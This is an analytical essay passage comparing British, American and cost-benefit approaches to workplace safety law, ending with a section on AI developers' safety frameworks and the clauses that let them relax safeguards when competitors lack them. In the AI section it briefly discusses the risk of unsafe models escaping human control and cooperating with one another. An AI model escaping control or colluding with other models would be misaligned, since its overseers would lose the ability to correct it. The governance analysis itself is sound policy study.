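The word "gross" has weaker legal support than its long use suggests. Elliott and Appleby point out that the court in *Edwards* had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice to compare them, so Asquith's test did not decide the case. Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham*, none of the House of Lords judges used Asquith's phrase. Three preferred an older formula, under which the question was simply whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk.

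The most direct criticism of the test came in *Baker*, where Lord Mance, who sided with the employers, called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In his view, the statute required an employer simply to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. The two dissenting judges referred to gross disproportion in their reasoning. The case concerned the Factories Act 1961, but the relevant words are much the same in the 1974 Act. Later in 2011, the Court of Appeal said that *Baker* was relevant to prosecutions under the newer Act, mainly on the question of foreseeable risks, but did not rule on whether disproportion must be gross.

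In the valve example, the word could raise the limit from £33,000 to as much as £330,000. Elliott and Appleby would set the limit below £33,000 in criminal cases. They argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil wrong, and that the law should express the difference in money. If a life is valued at £1.5 million for civil claims, they suggest about £0.5 million for prosecutions.

They reach the lower figure partly because a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody can calculate a measure's cost and benefit exactly. That argument is hard to reconcile with their own account of the Act, under which the prosecutor must prove that there was a risk and the employer must then prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. Doubt about the cost of a valve should therefore count against the employer.

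The regulators have kept the gross disproportion test. It is still the test in HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, updated in 2023. In October 2025, ONR called it the usual test and cited *Edwards* and later rulings as its basis.

The pressure for change came from the nuclear industry. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist, recommended legislation requiring measures to be proportionate to the risk, without the word "grossly". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects consequences well beyond nuclear power. His law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a nearly identical test to the taskforce, so he is hardly neutral. He also attributes the criticism in *Baker* to "the Court", but the passage he quotes contains the words "in my view", which suggests that it was one judge's opinion.

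In March 2026 the UK government accepted that the law needed clarifying. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, after consulting industry and trade unions, and to maintain the existing level of protection. This may turn out to be quite different from abolishing the term, which is what the taskforce wanted. The government's own summary supports the case for a definition, because it states the test backwards. Under its wording, duty holders must act provided the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, which, read literally, would excuse a firm from the cheapest and most effective measures.

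The reformers do have examples of excess. ONR has acknowledged that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. The UK government's main example is ONR's target for the radiation dose a member of the public receives from a nuclear site, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could regulate a toxic substance, but the British duty has no such threshold. ONR says that a firm may have to further reduce even a risk that most people would accept in daily life, although its inspectors will not usually press it to do so.

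Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), distrust the government's description of caution as inefficiency. They argue that changing the starting point for judging what is proportionate could significantly alter how regulators carry out their legal duties. They also worry about ministers' influence over ONR. ONR currently believes it has no lawful authority to consider national aims such as maintaining the electricity supply, but the government plans to let it take account of economic growth, national security and the climate. ONR might then consider arguments about Britain's competitive position, though one company's inability to pay would remain irrelevant.

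The government said it would consult by the summer of 2026 and settle the definition before the end of the year. The wider programme has moved slowly. At the end of September, Wangmo reported a think tank's finding that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications about risk were more than 90 days late. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that the government expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027.

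### What the British duty does well

A factory owner owes the duty as soon as the factory starts using a new solvent, whereas OSHA may need years to write a standard. The duty also becomes more demanding as the danger grows. If the solvent turns out to be worse than anyone thought, the benefit of ventilation rises and the factor may rise too.

The British duty also does not depend on when the weakest firms can comply. The single American deadline for asbestos let cleaner plants delay improvements they could have made at once. A British employer in that position would have to make them as soon as reasonably practicable. Its slower competitors would not be exempt because they were poor, and could not use their own past neglect as evidence of what is practicable.

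When the 1974 Act became law, more than 650 people a year died at work in the UK. By the time Elliott and Appleby wrote, in the years after *Baker*, the figure was below 200. They credit the Act with some of the fall but say other social and economic trends may have contributed. The decline of dangerous industries such as coal mining must be one of them, and the totals cannot be used to separate its effect from that of the Act, let alone that of one phrase in the Act.

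The duty applies quickly, but it gives firms less certainty. In 2008 a House of Commons committee complained that "reasonable practicability" was unclear and could add to employers' burdens. It asked for a review by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, but the government refused. A careful firm also can't be sure that its competitors will act when it does. They owe the same duty, but each first judges for itself what to do, and an inspector may not visit for years. In the meantime, a firm that acts promptly could lose customers. The common deadline in an American standard is meant to prevent this.

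Britain does use common rules for some hazards. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set legal limits on radiation doses, and the UK government has said its nuclear reforms will not reopen them. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 2002 limit lead in workplace air and in workers' blood. HSE has consulted on strengthening those protections, according to Scottish Engineering's *Health and Safety Update*. These limits work much like PELs, but meeting them may not be enough. The radiation regulations also require employers to restrict exposure so far as is reasonably practicable, so a site whose doses are all within the legal limit may still have to pay for better shielding.

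## The cost-benefit view: feasibility asks the wrong question

British law lets an employer refuse a safety measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure if its costs exceed its benefits at all. A regulator who uses it values the costs and benefits of each possible rule in money, and chooses the rule whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. *Against Feasibility Analysis* (Masur and Posner 2010) uses this standard to argue that OSHA's feasibility test leads to both too much and too little regulation, and should have "no place in government regulation".

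### Too strict on the rich, too lenient on the poor

In the cost-benefit view, a firm should take a precaution whenever the extra safety is worth more than it costs. Protecting a worker's lungs is worth the same in a profitable industry as in a struggling one, so the industry's profits should not affect the rule.

Under OSHA's test, the strictness of a limit depends heavily on an industry's profits. If an industry is rich, OSHA can keep tightening a limit well after the extra safety stops being worth the cost, and consumers will pay for it. Masur and Posner, quoted in Waisman (2016), *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, say that agencies should not issue a rule that barely reduces a risk at great cost to consumers, "even if it does not close any plants". In a poor industry, OSHA has to stop early and leave a dangerous practice alone because fixing it would shut plants. Posner said in a post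 on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that such a test should appeal to neither supporters nor opponents of regulation.

### The chromium limit

Their OSHA example is hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen that electroplaters and welders breathe in. In 2002 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered OSHA to stop delaying a new standard, as the court recounted in *Pub Citizen Health v. OSHA* (2009). In 2004 OSHA proposed to cut the PEL from 52 micrograms per cubic metre to 1, but it set the limit at 5 in the final rule of February 2006.

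The main obstacle to the stricter limit was electroplating job shops, which plate other companies' parts. At a limit of 1, compliance would have cost the electroplating industry 2.7% of its revenue and 65% of its profits. OSHA concluded that this could jeopardise the industry's competitive structure, but that the shops could afford to comply with a limit of 5.

Masur and Posner compared OSHA's estimates of costs and benefits at six possible limits. David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University and the leading defender of feasibility analysis, reprinted the figures in his reply, *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011).

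| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60–1,587 | 1,762–1,815 |
| 0.5 | 57–1,496 | 996–1,033 |
| 1 | 53–1,382 | 552–570 |
| 5 | 36–896 | 273–282 |
| 10 | 25–584 | 165–170 |
| 20 | 13–288 | 109–112 |

If the highest benefit figures are right, a limit of 1 is best. Its net benefit is about $830 million, compared with $623 million for OSHA's limit of 5, so OSHA was too lenient. If the lowest figures are right, none of the six limits is worth its cost. Masur and Posner thought the best limit was probably between 1 and 10.

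OSHA's choice of 5 falls inside that range. At the midpoint of each estimate, its net benefit is about $189 million, higher than the $157 million at 1 or the $137 million at 10. The example is good evidence that OSHA chose its limit without comparing costs and benefits, but much weaker evidence that the limit was wrong.

Driesen uses the same table to argue against cost-benefit analysis. At every limit except 0.25, the costs fall within the range of possible benefits, so an analyst cannot tell whether the rule is worth having. He also distrusts midpoints, since nothing suggests that the truth lies in the middle. He says feasibility analysis pointed clearly to a limit of 5 because OSHA had found that any stricter limit would destroy at least one industry, but this overstates the finding. OSHA thought a price rise of 2.7% was unlikely to eliminate electroplating, and worried mainly about the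 industry's older and less profitable firms.

Another flaw in the chromium rule was that OSHA applied one limit to every industry it covered, so a rich industry could escape a stricter limit because it shared a hazard with a poor one. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued in its *Post-Hearing Comments on OSHA's Proposed Hexavalent Chromium Rule* that a limit of 0.25 was feasible. It said that electroplating and welding were the only significant industries in which cost was even remotely an issue, and that almost half of their workers already had air that clean. The Third Circuit accepted the single limit, partly because OSHA had consistently set uniform limits.

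### Is a closure a loss?

Masur and Posner doubt that OSHA should count closures at all. A firm that shuts a plant may move its workers to another one, and other firms dismiss workers without closing anything. People who lose their jobs usually find new ones, so economists have traditionally treated the loss as temporary and small compared with consumers' gains or losses. If the hardship matters, an agency can estimate the number of lost jobs directly and add their cost to the rule's other costs.

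When a firm fails, its workers, its buildings and its customers' money go elsewhere, so society loses only the difference between what they produced before and what they produce afterwards. If the business is dangerous enough, there may be no loss. In a book with Matthew Adler, Posner wrote that "a sufficiently harmful industry should be bankrupted".

Closures are also an unstable measure. An industry that has just paid for one rule can afford less of the next, so the protection its workers get depends on the order in which agencies write the rules. It is also unclear how many closures are too many. In Masur and Posner's other example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was regulating pollution from 158 paper mills and could choose among rules that would close two, four or nine of them. It chose the rule that would close two, and nothing in the idea of feasibility explains why four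 would have been too many.

### Driesen's defence: who bears the cost

Driesen (2005), in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, argued that agencies should regulate serious hazards as strictly as they can without causing widespread plant shutdowns. He reasoned that the harm a cost does depends on how many people share it.

In his 2011 reply, Driesen imagines a rule that would cost television makers $10 million and save one worker from a painful death from cancer. If the industry sells a million sets a year, each set costs $10 more and hardly anybody is worse off. If the $10 million instead shuts down much of the industry and puts 10,000 people permanently out of work, the total cost is the same. An analyst who looks only at totals would reject the rule in both cases, since agencies usually value a life at less than $10 million. Driesen would adopt it in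 the first case, but thinks Congress could reasonably tell an agency to hold back in the second.

He accuses Masur and Posner of assuming their conclusion. They call a rule excessive when its costs exceed its benefits, so any other test will look defective. He also notes that they sometimes require only that benefits exceed costs and sometimes that net benefits be as large as possible. With the highest benefit figures, five of the six chromium limits meet the weaker requirement, that benefits exceed costs.

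As for closures, Driesen thinks losing a job does people much more harm than the loss of wages alone. They also lose colleagues, part of their identity and their sense of control over their lives, and he cites research finding that they remain less happy after they return to work. He calls the argument about transfers very weak, because plant closures accounted for between 43% and 49% of long-term employees' job losses in official surveys covering 2001 to 2007. He concedes that jobs also disappear at plants that stay open, but considers those losses harder to predict.

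However, as Waisman points out, a dollar from each of 100,000 people is still $100,000, and someone trying to maximise total well-being must give it some weight. The problem grows with the number of rules, because a household that would never notice one $10 increase may notice fifty. Driesen answers that legislators should review the accumulated cost of whole regulatory programmes after the fact, but this leaves an agency free to ignore that cost when it writes a new rule.

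Waisman thinks the argument is better framed in terms of fairness between individuals. Tightening the chromium limit from 10 to 5 cost about $112 million. It cut each exposed worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. That reduction was worth more than $4,000 to the worker at the value OSHA placed on a life, while the cost to each consumer was probably well under $100. On this view, the worker has the stronger claim, even if a limit of 10 would have left society slightly better off overall.

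### Whose numbers are worse?

Driesen argues that feasibility analysis is more practical because an agency can complete it with less disputed data. The agency needs the cost of the controls, the number of plants and an estimate of how many will close. For a cost-benefit analysis, it also needs the cost of the controls, but must then predict how many people will fall ill and put a price on their lives. Agencies usually infer that price from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Driesen says an agency could defend a figure as low as $2.6 million or as high as $42.3 million, depending on which workers are studied. The agency must also decide how to treat harms that nobody can quantify, which in the chromium case included every illness except cancer.

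Masur and Posner complained that an agency can change the result of a feasibility analysis by redefining the industry, since ten closures may be a disaster for the makers of one product but trivial for manufacturing as a whole. Driesen replied that cost-benefit analysis has the same weakness. When a federal court struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, it first put the rule's cost at roughly $2 million to $4 million per life saved, and later at $43 million to $76 million. The lower figures covered all asbestos products, and the higher ones covered only asbestos pipe.

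The two problems are less alike than he suggests. Looking at pipe separately showed the court that banning it provided much less safety per dollar than the rest of the ban. An agency doing cost-benefit analysis can keep dividing an industry, down to the single plant, and learn more each time. If an agency doing feasibility analysis divides that far, each firm counts as its own industry, so any closure counts as destroying an industry.

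His answer about future technology is stronger. Masur and Posner said that feasibility analysis either limits agencies to existing equipment or forces them to ban the substance. But anyone who estimates costs has to decide whether to count on future inventions, which is why economists' estimates of the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions differ widely. Under the feasibility test, an agency only has to show that the new equipment will probably work and won't bankrupt the industry, while a cost-benefit test would require a defensible estimate of the price of equipment that nobody has built yet.

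Driesen also shows that the order of rules matters under either method. Suppose that protecting fish from factories' water intakes costs $100 million. In a polluted river, the rule saves five million fish worth $10 each, or $50 million, and fails a cost-benefit test. If another rule cleans up the river first, the same protection saves twenty million fish, worth $200 million, and passes. A cost-benefit analyst would therefore reject the rule while the river was polluted and most needed protection.

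According to these replies, the two methods are about equally reliable, but cost-benefit analysis is more complicated. The replies do not show how to choose when safety really would close an industry. Driesen admits this and says it is one reason he gives the feasibility principle only two cheers.

### Keating: harm is not an ordinary cost

In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Gregory Keating (2018) defends a duty to reduce serious risks as far as possible without ending the activity that creates them. He rejects the idea that a serious injury has a correct price. A person may sensibly accept a small risk of death for more money, because the same person bears the risk and gets the money. But in a factory, one person may get cancer so that others can have cheaper goods, and Keating thinks it is a mistake to treat these people as a single person making a trade.

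He adds that harms and benefits with the same monetary value are not equally important. Death, disability and disease take away the basic abilities people need to do anything else, and few benefits add as much to those abilities. People therefore owe it to one another to prevent serious harm before pursuing ordinary gains.

This explains better than Driesen's account why OSHA should be strict, but explains less well why that strictness should have a limit. If a worker's life matters more than other people's cheaper goods, it is hard to see why the survival of a trivial business should outweigh that life. Waisman would protect an industry only if it remains beneficial overall. That seems right, but it brings back the weighing of benefits against harms that the feasibility test was meant to avoid.

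Keating's version may also allow stricter limits than OSHA's. Wright's test protects an industry's competitive structure as well as its existence, but a rule can close many small shops without ending the activity. Electroplating, for example, would probably have survived a chromium limit of 1, with fewer and larger firms. Keating does speak elsewhere of the activity's long-term flourishing, so he might not accept that limit.

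### Sunstein's reading of the Act

Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wanted courts to bring cost-benefit analysis into the existing Act. His *Is OSHA Unconstitutional?* (2008) starts from the Act's general definition, "reasonably necessary or appropriate", which is almost the only instruction OSHA has for regulating ladders, tractors and electrical equipment. The Constitution requires Congress to give agencies an intelligible principle to follow, and Sunstein doubted that these words supplied one. A federal appeals court accepted OSHA's narrower reading of the definition in 1994, but in 2001 the Supreme Court said an agency cannot fix an excessive grant of power by choosing to limit itself.

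Sunstein preferred that courts read the definition as requiring OSHA to balance costs against benefits. He argued that a rule is hardly "reasonably necessary" if its benefits do not justify its costs. Under his test, OSHA could not act where the costs far exceeded the benefits, but large gains to workers could justify a rule even if their monetary value was somewhat less than its cost. A rule that cost $900 million and produced safety benefits worth $800 million might well pass. His test is closer to the British one than to Masur and Posner's.

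The argument does not apply to PELs, because under the cotton dust ruling the general definition cannot override "to the extent feasible". Courts could therefore adopt Sunstein's reading for ladder standards without changing the chromium limit. Sunstein accepts that "feasible" does not mean balancing costs against benefits. He imagines a standard for a toxic substance that costs $900 million and saves five workers from serious illness. At his figure of about $6 million a life, the benefit is at most $30 million. OSHA would still have to issue the standard if the industry could bear the cost, because under section 6(b)(5) "no employee" shall suffer material impairment.

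### One solvent, two industries

Suppose drug makers and furniture strippers use the same solvent. In each industry, 5,000 people work with it, and it kills six of them a year. Ventilation would cost each industry $20 million a year and prevent five of the deaths. Enclosing the tanks as well would cost another $25 million a year and prevent the sixth. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, ventilation is worth $50 million a year and enclosure is worth $10 million.

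The drug makers earn $1 billion a year on sales of $10 billion. The furniture strippers earn $16 million on sales of $400 million, and would lose their customers to importers if they raised prices.

| Test | Drug makers | Furniture strippers |
|---|---|---|
| Economic feasibility | Ventilation and enclosure | Neither |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Ventilation | Ventilation |
| Gross disproportion | Ventilation and enclosure | Ventilation and enclosure |

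If OSHA sets a separate limit for each industry, it must require both measures of the drug makers, because they can easily afford them. It cannot require even ventilation of the furniture strippers, because that alone would cost more than their whole profit. If OSHA instead set a single limit, as it did for chromium, the drug makers might not have to do anything either, in which case all twelve deaths a year would continue instead of six.

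Masur and Posner's criticism looks strongest for the furniture strippers. If ventilation closed them all, the six deaths would stop, a gain of $60 million a year. The owners would lose $16 million a year, and the customers very little if importers charge similar prices. That leaves a net gain of $44 million a year to weigh against 5,000 lost jobs. If each lost job does $40,000 worth of harm, the gain makes up for the $200 million total in less than five years. But the result depends on the harm per lost job, which Driesen thinks nobody can measure. He would say that $40,000 leaves out most of what the workers lose, and at $400,000 each, it would take more than 45 years.

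He could also point out that the people at risk are the ones who could lose their jobs. Ventilation would lower each worker's yearly chance of dying by one in a thousand, and many of them might prefer that risk to unemployment. He could not use this defence if the factory were poisoning its neighbours.

For the drug makers, cost-benefit analysis looks worse. Enclosure would add 0.25% to their prices, or ten cents on a $40 prescription. A regulator who refuses to require it lets one worker die each year to save customers ten cents per prescription. Masur and Posner could answer that $25 million might save two or more lives elsewhere. That may be true, but customers will keep the savings, and nothing obliges anyone to spend the money on safety.

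Gross disproportion gives the strictest result here because a factor of three, the most Locke suggested for workers, can require spending up to $30 million on enclosure. If enclosure cost $80 million, a British inspector would probably not demand it from either industry, but OSHA would still have to demand it from the drug makers.

### Which objections apply in Britain

The complaint about lenient treatment of poor industries does not apply to the British test, since an employer's poverty is no excuse. British inspectors also don't need to define an industry's boundaries, except when they look for good practice at similar sites. The complaint about excessive strictness partly applies. By Masur and Posner's standard, the $25 million enclosure wastes $15 million a year in each industry. The British test limits such waste through the disproportion factor, while the only limit under the American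 test is the industry's wealth.

Driesen's criticisms are harder for the British to answer. He says Sunstein favours a version of cost-benefit analysis in which costs must not grossly exceed benefits, and he objects that a regulator's choice of where "grossly" begins is bound to be arbitrary. HSE has no formula for this either. Driesen's doubts about pricing lives matter less, because most British firms follow good practice and never have to do the calculation.

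His objection about jobs applies fully here. The furniture strippers would have to install both measures or close, and the 5,000 jobs would probably not count, because ONR excludes sacrifices outside the employer's own undertaking. An inspector might give the owners longer to comply, but if they could never afford the ventilation, extra time would only postpone the closures.

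## The AI companies' view: safeguards may depend on competitors

A furniture stripper who objects to ventilation says it costs too much. AI companies that want to be able to relax a safeguard usually argue instead that it does little good if a competitor's model lacks it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, studied the companies' safety policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. They thought companies might also fear falling behind, but found no explicit statement of this in the policies.

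These policies, often called safety frameworks, list the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards it will adopt if a model has those capabilities. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025. GovAI counted at least six that judged the risk from their own models partly by comparison with competitors' models.

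### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has the most detailed competitor clause. It applies when another frontier developer builds or releases, without comparable safeguards, a system with "High or Critical capability" in an area that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

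Staying more protective than a careless rival does not require much. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 30% and still be more protective. The main protection is therefore the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the wording may change.

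Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it said that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but that month's version of its Frontier Safety Framework still lets it adjust its recommended security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. A thief gains little by stealing a model if a similar one is easy to get. This condition is narrower than OpenAI's because the other models must be publicly available, but the passage does not require Google DeepMind to announce the change or keep its security stronger than other developers'.

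Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Meta calls a model's risk critical only if a specific disaster would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this means a second model with the same dangerous ability might never count as critical. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with existing research and tools "such as internet search", which may not include rival models, so its provision may not be a competitor clause. GovAI's six organisations therefore have quite different provisions.

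### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Competitors' actions could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

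In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the exception, alongside a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

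Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

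Some safeguards do not depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters and limits on who can use a model without those filters. The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it wants all developers to do is greater for more advanced AI. If models could do the work of all its researchers, Anthropic would want every developer to protect its models from theft even by well-funded attackers, but its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects that may or may not achieve that protection.

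Anthropic's previous policy had contained a competitor clause since October 2024, so the company's statement that it applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" isn't quite right. The rewrite changed the default. Anthropic used to need a reason to go ahead without the required safeguards, but now it promises to delay only in certain circumstances.

Anthropic makes two promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay its own until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

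A single careless competitor with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from both promises. A secretive competitor might too, because Anthropic would lack the evidence that each promise requires. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain the decision in a published risk report. The report must cover what Anthropic knows about competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. These rules would make such a decision more visible, but they do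 not set a minimum level of safety.

### Why one firm's restraint may achieve little

Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could each help a terrorist make a weapon. If only one company blocks requests for that help, the terrorist will use the other company's model. The first company will have paid for a safeguard, and perhaps annoyed some honest customers, without preventing the attack.

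Dust control in a cotton mill protects that mill's workers whatever other mills do. The Senate committee of 1970 worried that competition would stop careful employers from investing in safety, but it had no reason to doubt that the investment would work. An AI company can argue both that competition discourages investment in safeguards and that, for some kinds of misuse, its safeguards may not prevent harm if competitors lack them. For those kinds of misuse, it has a better case than the mill owners had.

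Restraint might even make matters worse. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Some critics who want a much longer slowdown accept part of this reasoning when it is applied to countries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says the United States should pause AI research and seek a deal with China. If the deal failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

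In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrated the argument with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

The 20-point advantage in this example comes entirely from Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. If it used a competitor clause to cut its safeguards until its chance of success was 62%, staying in the race would gain only two points. Even that gain could disappear if Anthropic's presence made everyone else go faster. The argument therefore justifies a careful company's decision to stay in the race better than it justifies a decision to become less careful.

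Anthropic's chief executive also gives a reason to think that one company's safeguards matter more than the terrorist example implies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through the industry. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a safeguard at one company can also reduce the risk from its rivals, and removing it can increase that risk.

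Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's effort to lead also makes its rivals race towards more powerful AI. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei partly concedes this point.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

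### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues accept that relaxing a safeguard can seem reasonable when a similar model lacks it. Their main objection is that a company can rarely know enough about the other model. The company would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it looks, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

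Companies have trouble with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards, it was still working out whether the model had reached the capability that required them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on press releases, which can exaggerate the model's capabilities. The rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure is likely to underestimate them. Either mistake would make the company too ready to lower its own safeguards.

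The terrorist example also depends on the terrorist knowing about the weaker model and being able to switch to it easily. Many people may only know the most famous chatbot, so relaxing its safeguards could help an attacker who would never have found the alternative. An attacker might also do more harm with two models than with either alone, if the models are good at different things.

The companies' argument is weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. A rival without the safeguard and with one million users harms ten people. If a company with 100 million users drops the same safeguard, it harms another 1,000, and the rival's lack of the safeguard does almost nothing to reduce that number.

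The researchers make a similar point about loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model nearly doubles the risk, and the two might cooperate or make each other more dangerous.

Small increases can also add up. If six developers in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, and each considers its own increase too small to matter, the total ends up 34% higher. Safeguards could also collapse suddenly, since one careless developer could give all the others a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival might slow the decline, but as the filter example shows, it still allows a very large drop in protection.

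Other industries usually treat comparisons with competitors differently. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the comparison sets a minimum level of safety. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They concede that one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already have it, but point out that such laboratories are strictly regulated.

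They also give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some places would hold all of them liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later removes it would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Williams and colleagues do not show that any company has used a competitor clause, or that such a clause has caused harm. Their objections are strongest for accidents and loss of control, and weaker for the narrow case of misuse where a rival's model is well known, easy to use and clearly as capable.

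Two months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the frameworks, also warned that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards collectively. It found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision. A company with such a policy can decline to pause even without a competitor clause.

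Outside graders do not rate the companies with the clearest clauses worst. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest, with Anthropic first overall. This may be because companies that promise more have more need of an exception.

### What the companies did in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week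 delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

None of Anthropic's competitors had to do the same, so the delay shows that a leading developer can slow part of its work alone. The company could afford to. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest stock market debut on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news of the delay. Investors may have valued the caution or thought the delay too short to matter, and one day's trading isn't enough to tell which.

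Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

The AI Futures Project estimated how far the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland writes that the median in its model is only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He attributes the small effect to Anthropic's own research continuing during the delay, so the estimate depends more on what Anthropic paused than on what its rivals did, and it doesn't prove that acting alone is useless. The estimate also measures only time. The delay could be far more valuable than a three-day postponement if six weeks are enough to stop someone from stealing the next model.

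Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training. Amodei suggested that legislation covering the whole industry set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days hardly worth commenting on. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach extremely powerful AI, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

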